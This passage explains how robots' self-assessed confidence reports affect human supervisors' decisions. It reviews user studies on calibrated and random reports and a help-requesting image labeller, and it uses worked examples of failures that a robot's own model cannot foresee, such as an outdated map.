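This method misses the failures the robot was most confident about, as with the model that lost its mop. A supervisor who never checks confident reports may never learn how often they are wrong. If she also checked 10 of the 60 confident reports at random, she would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the six failures. That would hardly reduce her losses this time, but over many missions she would learn whether the 95% reports still deserved less attention.

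### Do people decide better with a report?

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested how such reports affect decisions in an online study of 155 people. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid, but could see only the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had already explored. Hitting a crater ended the task, and debris threw the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could switch between steering the robot and letting it drive itself at any time, or abort the mission.

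Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the researchers calculated the report from 100 simulated drives. For others, they picked it at random to imitate a robot that is bad at assessing itself. The robot gave no report before the remaining tasks.

Participants earned a bonus that depended on their choices. They began each task with 5 points and lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they steered themselves. Someone who let the robot do all the driving could expect 5 × (1 − p) points, where p was its chance of failing. Aborting at the start left 2 points, so it was the better choice if p was above 60%.

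People had significantly fewer failures with calculated reports than with none. They also aborted more often when the robot gave a report, so some of the improvement may have come from giving up on missions that would have failed. Aborting is a good decision if the robot is expensive. People steered more when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence. They said they trusted the robot slightly more when it gave calculated reports, but the difference could be due to chance.

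The effect on failures was probably modest. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the published test result implies about 0.15. The test also treats about 900 tasks as independent, although each person did several.

Participants tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. A robot that assesses itself badly could therefore be worse than one that reports nothing, because it would mislead people about when to drive the robot themselves and when to leave it alone.

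*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* describes the opposite problem. It cites *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) for the finding that novices in particular ignored the robot's confidence, which harmed both trust and performance. The cited paper's abstract mentions no such harm, only better performance, better-informed choices of autonomy level and more trust. The two papers by Conlon's group are not independent evidence, because the project page *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making* lists both under the same 155-person study. Both problems could still be real, because an average can hide the people who follow a wrong report as well as those who ignore a correct one.

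A robot's report also gives only one of the two failure rates that the break-even rule compares. It covers how often the robot fails alone, but not how often it fails under supervision, which depends on the supervisor. Suppose a robot correctly reports a 30% chance of failing on a slope. An expert who would fail 10% of the time should take over, but a novice who would fail 50% of the time should let the robot act alone. If the robot reports "bad" confidence to both, the novice may take over by mistake.

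### A machine that asks for help

A later study suggests that better self-assessment can improve decisions even if the machine gets no better at its task. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), 16 people worked with software that labelled pictures of things like ships and dogs. Each person used two versions, both correct on 80% of the pictures. One took its confidence directly from the probability its network gave to the chosen label, which is often too high for wrong answers. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

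The software asked for help when its confidence was low, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to take over. Afterwards the person saw the software's label and its confidence. In the first round, with eight of the participants, the averages over 50 pictures were:

| | Confidence from label probability | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person took over unnecessarily | 9.4 times | 4.1 times |
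| Person let a wrong label through | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Each version got about 10 of the 50 pictures wrong. People let nearly half of these errors through with the first version and about a quarter with the second. Trust was also 34% higher with the second version. Warmsley and colleagues cite an earlier study of a similar task, in which showing people the label probabilities did not increase their trust. They suspect that those probabilities did not reliably indicate whether the software was right.

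A robot's supervisor has a harder job than these participants did. They could easily judge the software's requests, because anyone can see whether a picture shows a ship, and they saw how the software had done after each picture. A supervisor may not know whether a slope will hold the robot, and may wait hours to find out. All 16 participants were also engineers and scientists who had worked with AI before.

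*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a test closer to field conditions. In it, 21 people worked with a real ground robot that predicted its competence before the mission and updated the prediction along the way. The study was meant to test whether these predictions helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. The project page gives no results yet.

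### When the failure and the report have the same cause

Suppose the search robot plans a route on a map that doesn't show a fallen wall. The planner sends the robot towards the wall because the map shows open ground there, and the self-assessment predicts success for the same reason. The confident report therefore gives the supervisor no more reason to let the robot go than the plan already did, because both depend on the same wrong map.

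This matters more in unknown environments, as another invented example shows. A robot runs 100 missions at a test site and fails on 10. Six failures have causes that its model includes, such as a weak battery, and four come from errors in its map. The robot warns its supervisor before five of the six failures with modelled causes and none of the four map failures, and it never gives a false alarm. It is confident on the other 95 missions and fails on 5 of them, about 5%.

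At a new site, the map is worse and causes 14 failures instead of 4. The robot still gives five warnings, but now 15 of the 95 missions it was confident about fail, or about 16%. That is three times the earlier rate, although the software and the number of warnings are the same. Recalibrating the reports with data from the test site would not help, because the error rate there was lower.

The experiment with 155 people may contain a case of this. Some of the simulated robots moved at random half the time when they drove themselves. But according to the paper, the simulations behind the calculated reports used the robot's normal driving program. If the researchers did not change this for the erratic robots, those robots reported how well they would have done without the random movements.

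The solver quality score proposed by Israelsen and colleagues compares a robot's planner with a more powerful one that engineers trust. In their simulated delivery task, a planner that searched 9 steps ahead did well on a network of 13 road junctions. On a network of 45 junctions, planners that searched 7 and 10 steps ahead did far worse than the trusted planner, which searched 25. The score can thus show when a planner is too weak for its task. But if both planners use a map that doesn't show that a road is blocked, they may both choose a route along that road, and the score would miss the error.

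Evidence from outside the model is more useful. A fixed camera in a nuclear waste store could show that a drum is not where it appears on the rover's map. For robots like those in *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang and colleagues recommend checking every condition of a task against what the robot can observe now, including conditions it has already satisfied. This check would detect a dropped mop if the robot could see it.

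The robot can also misread what it observes. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* points out that a concrete block and a cardboard box may be the same size, but the box is much easier to drive over. A robot that mistakes the block for a box will add the wrong obstacle to its model and may report good confidence just before it gets stuck. The paper suggests that the supervisor could help the robot fill such gaps in its model. She can do so if she has a building plan, a second camera or a colleague who knows the site. If she sees only what the robot sees, she may make the same mistake.
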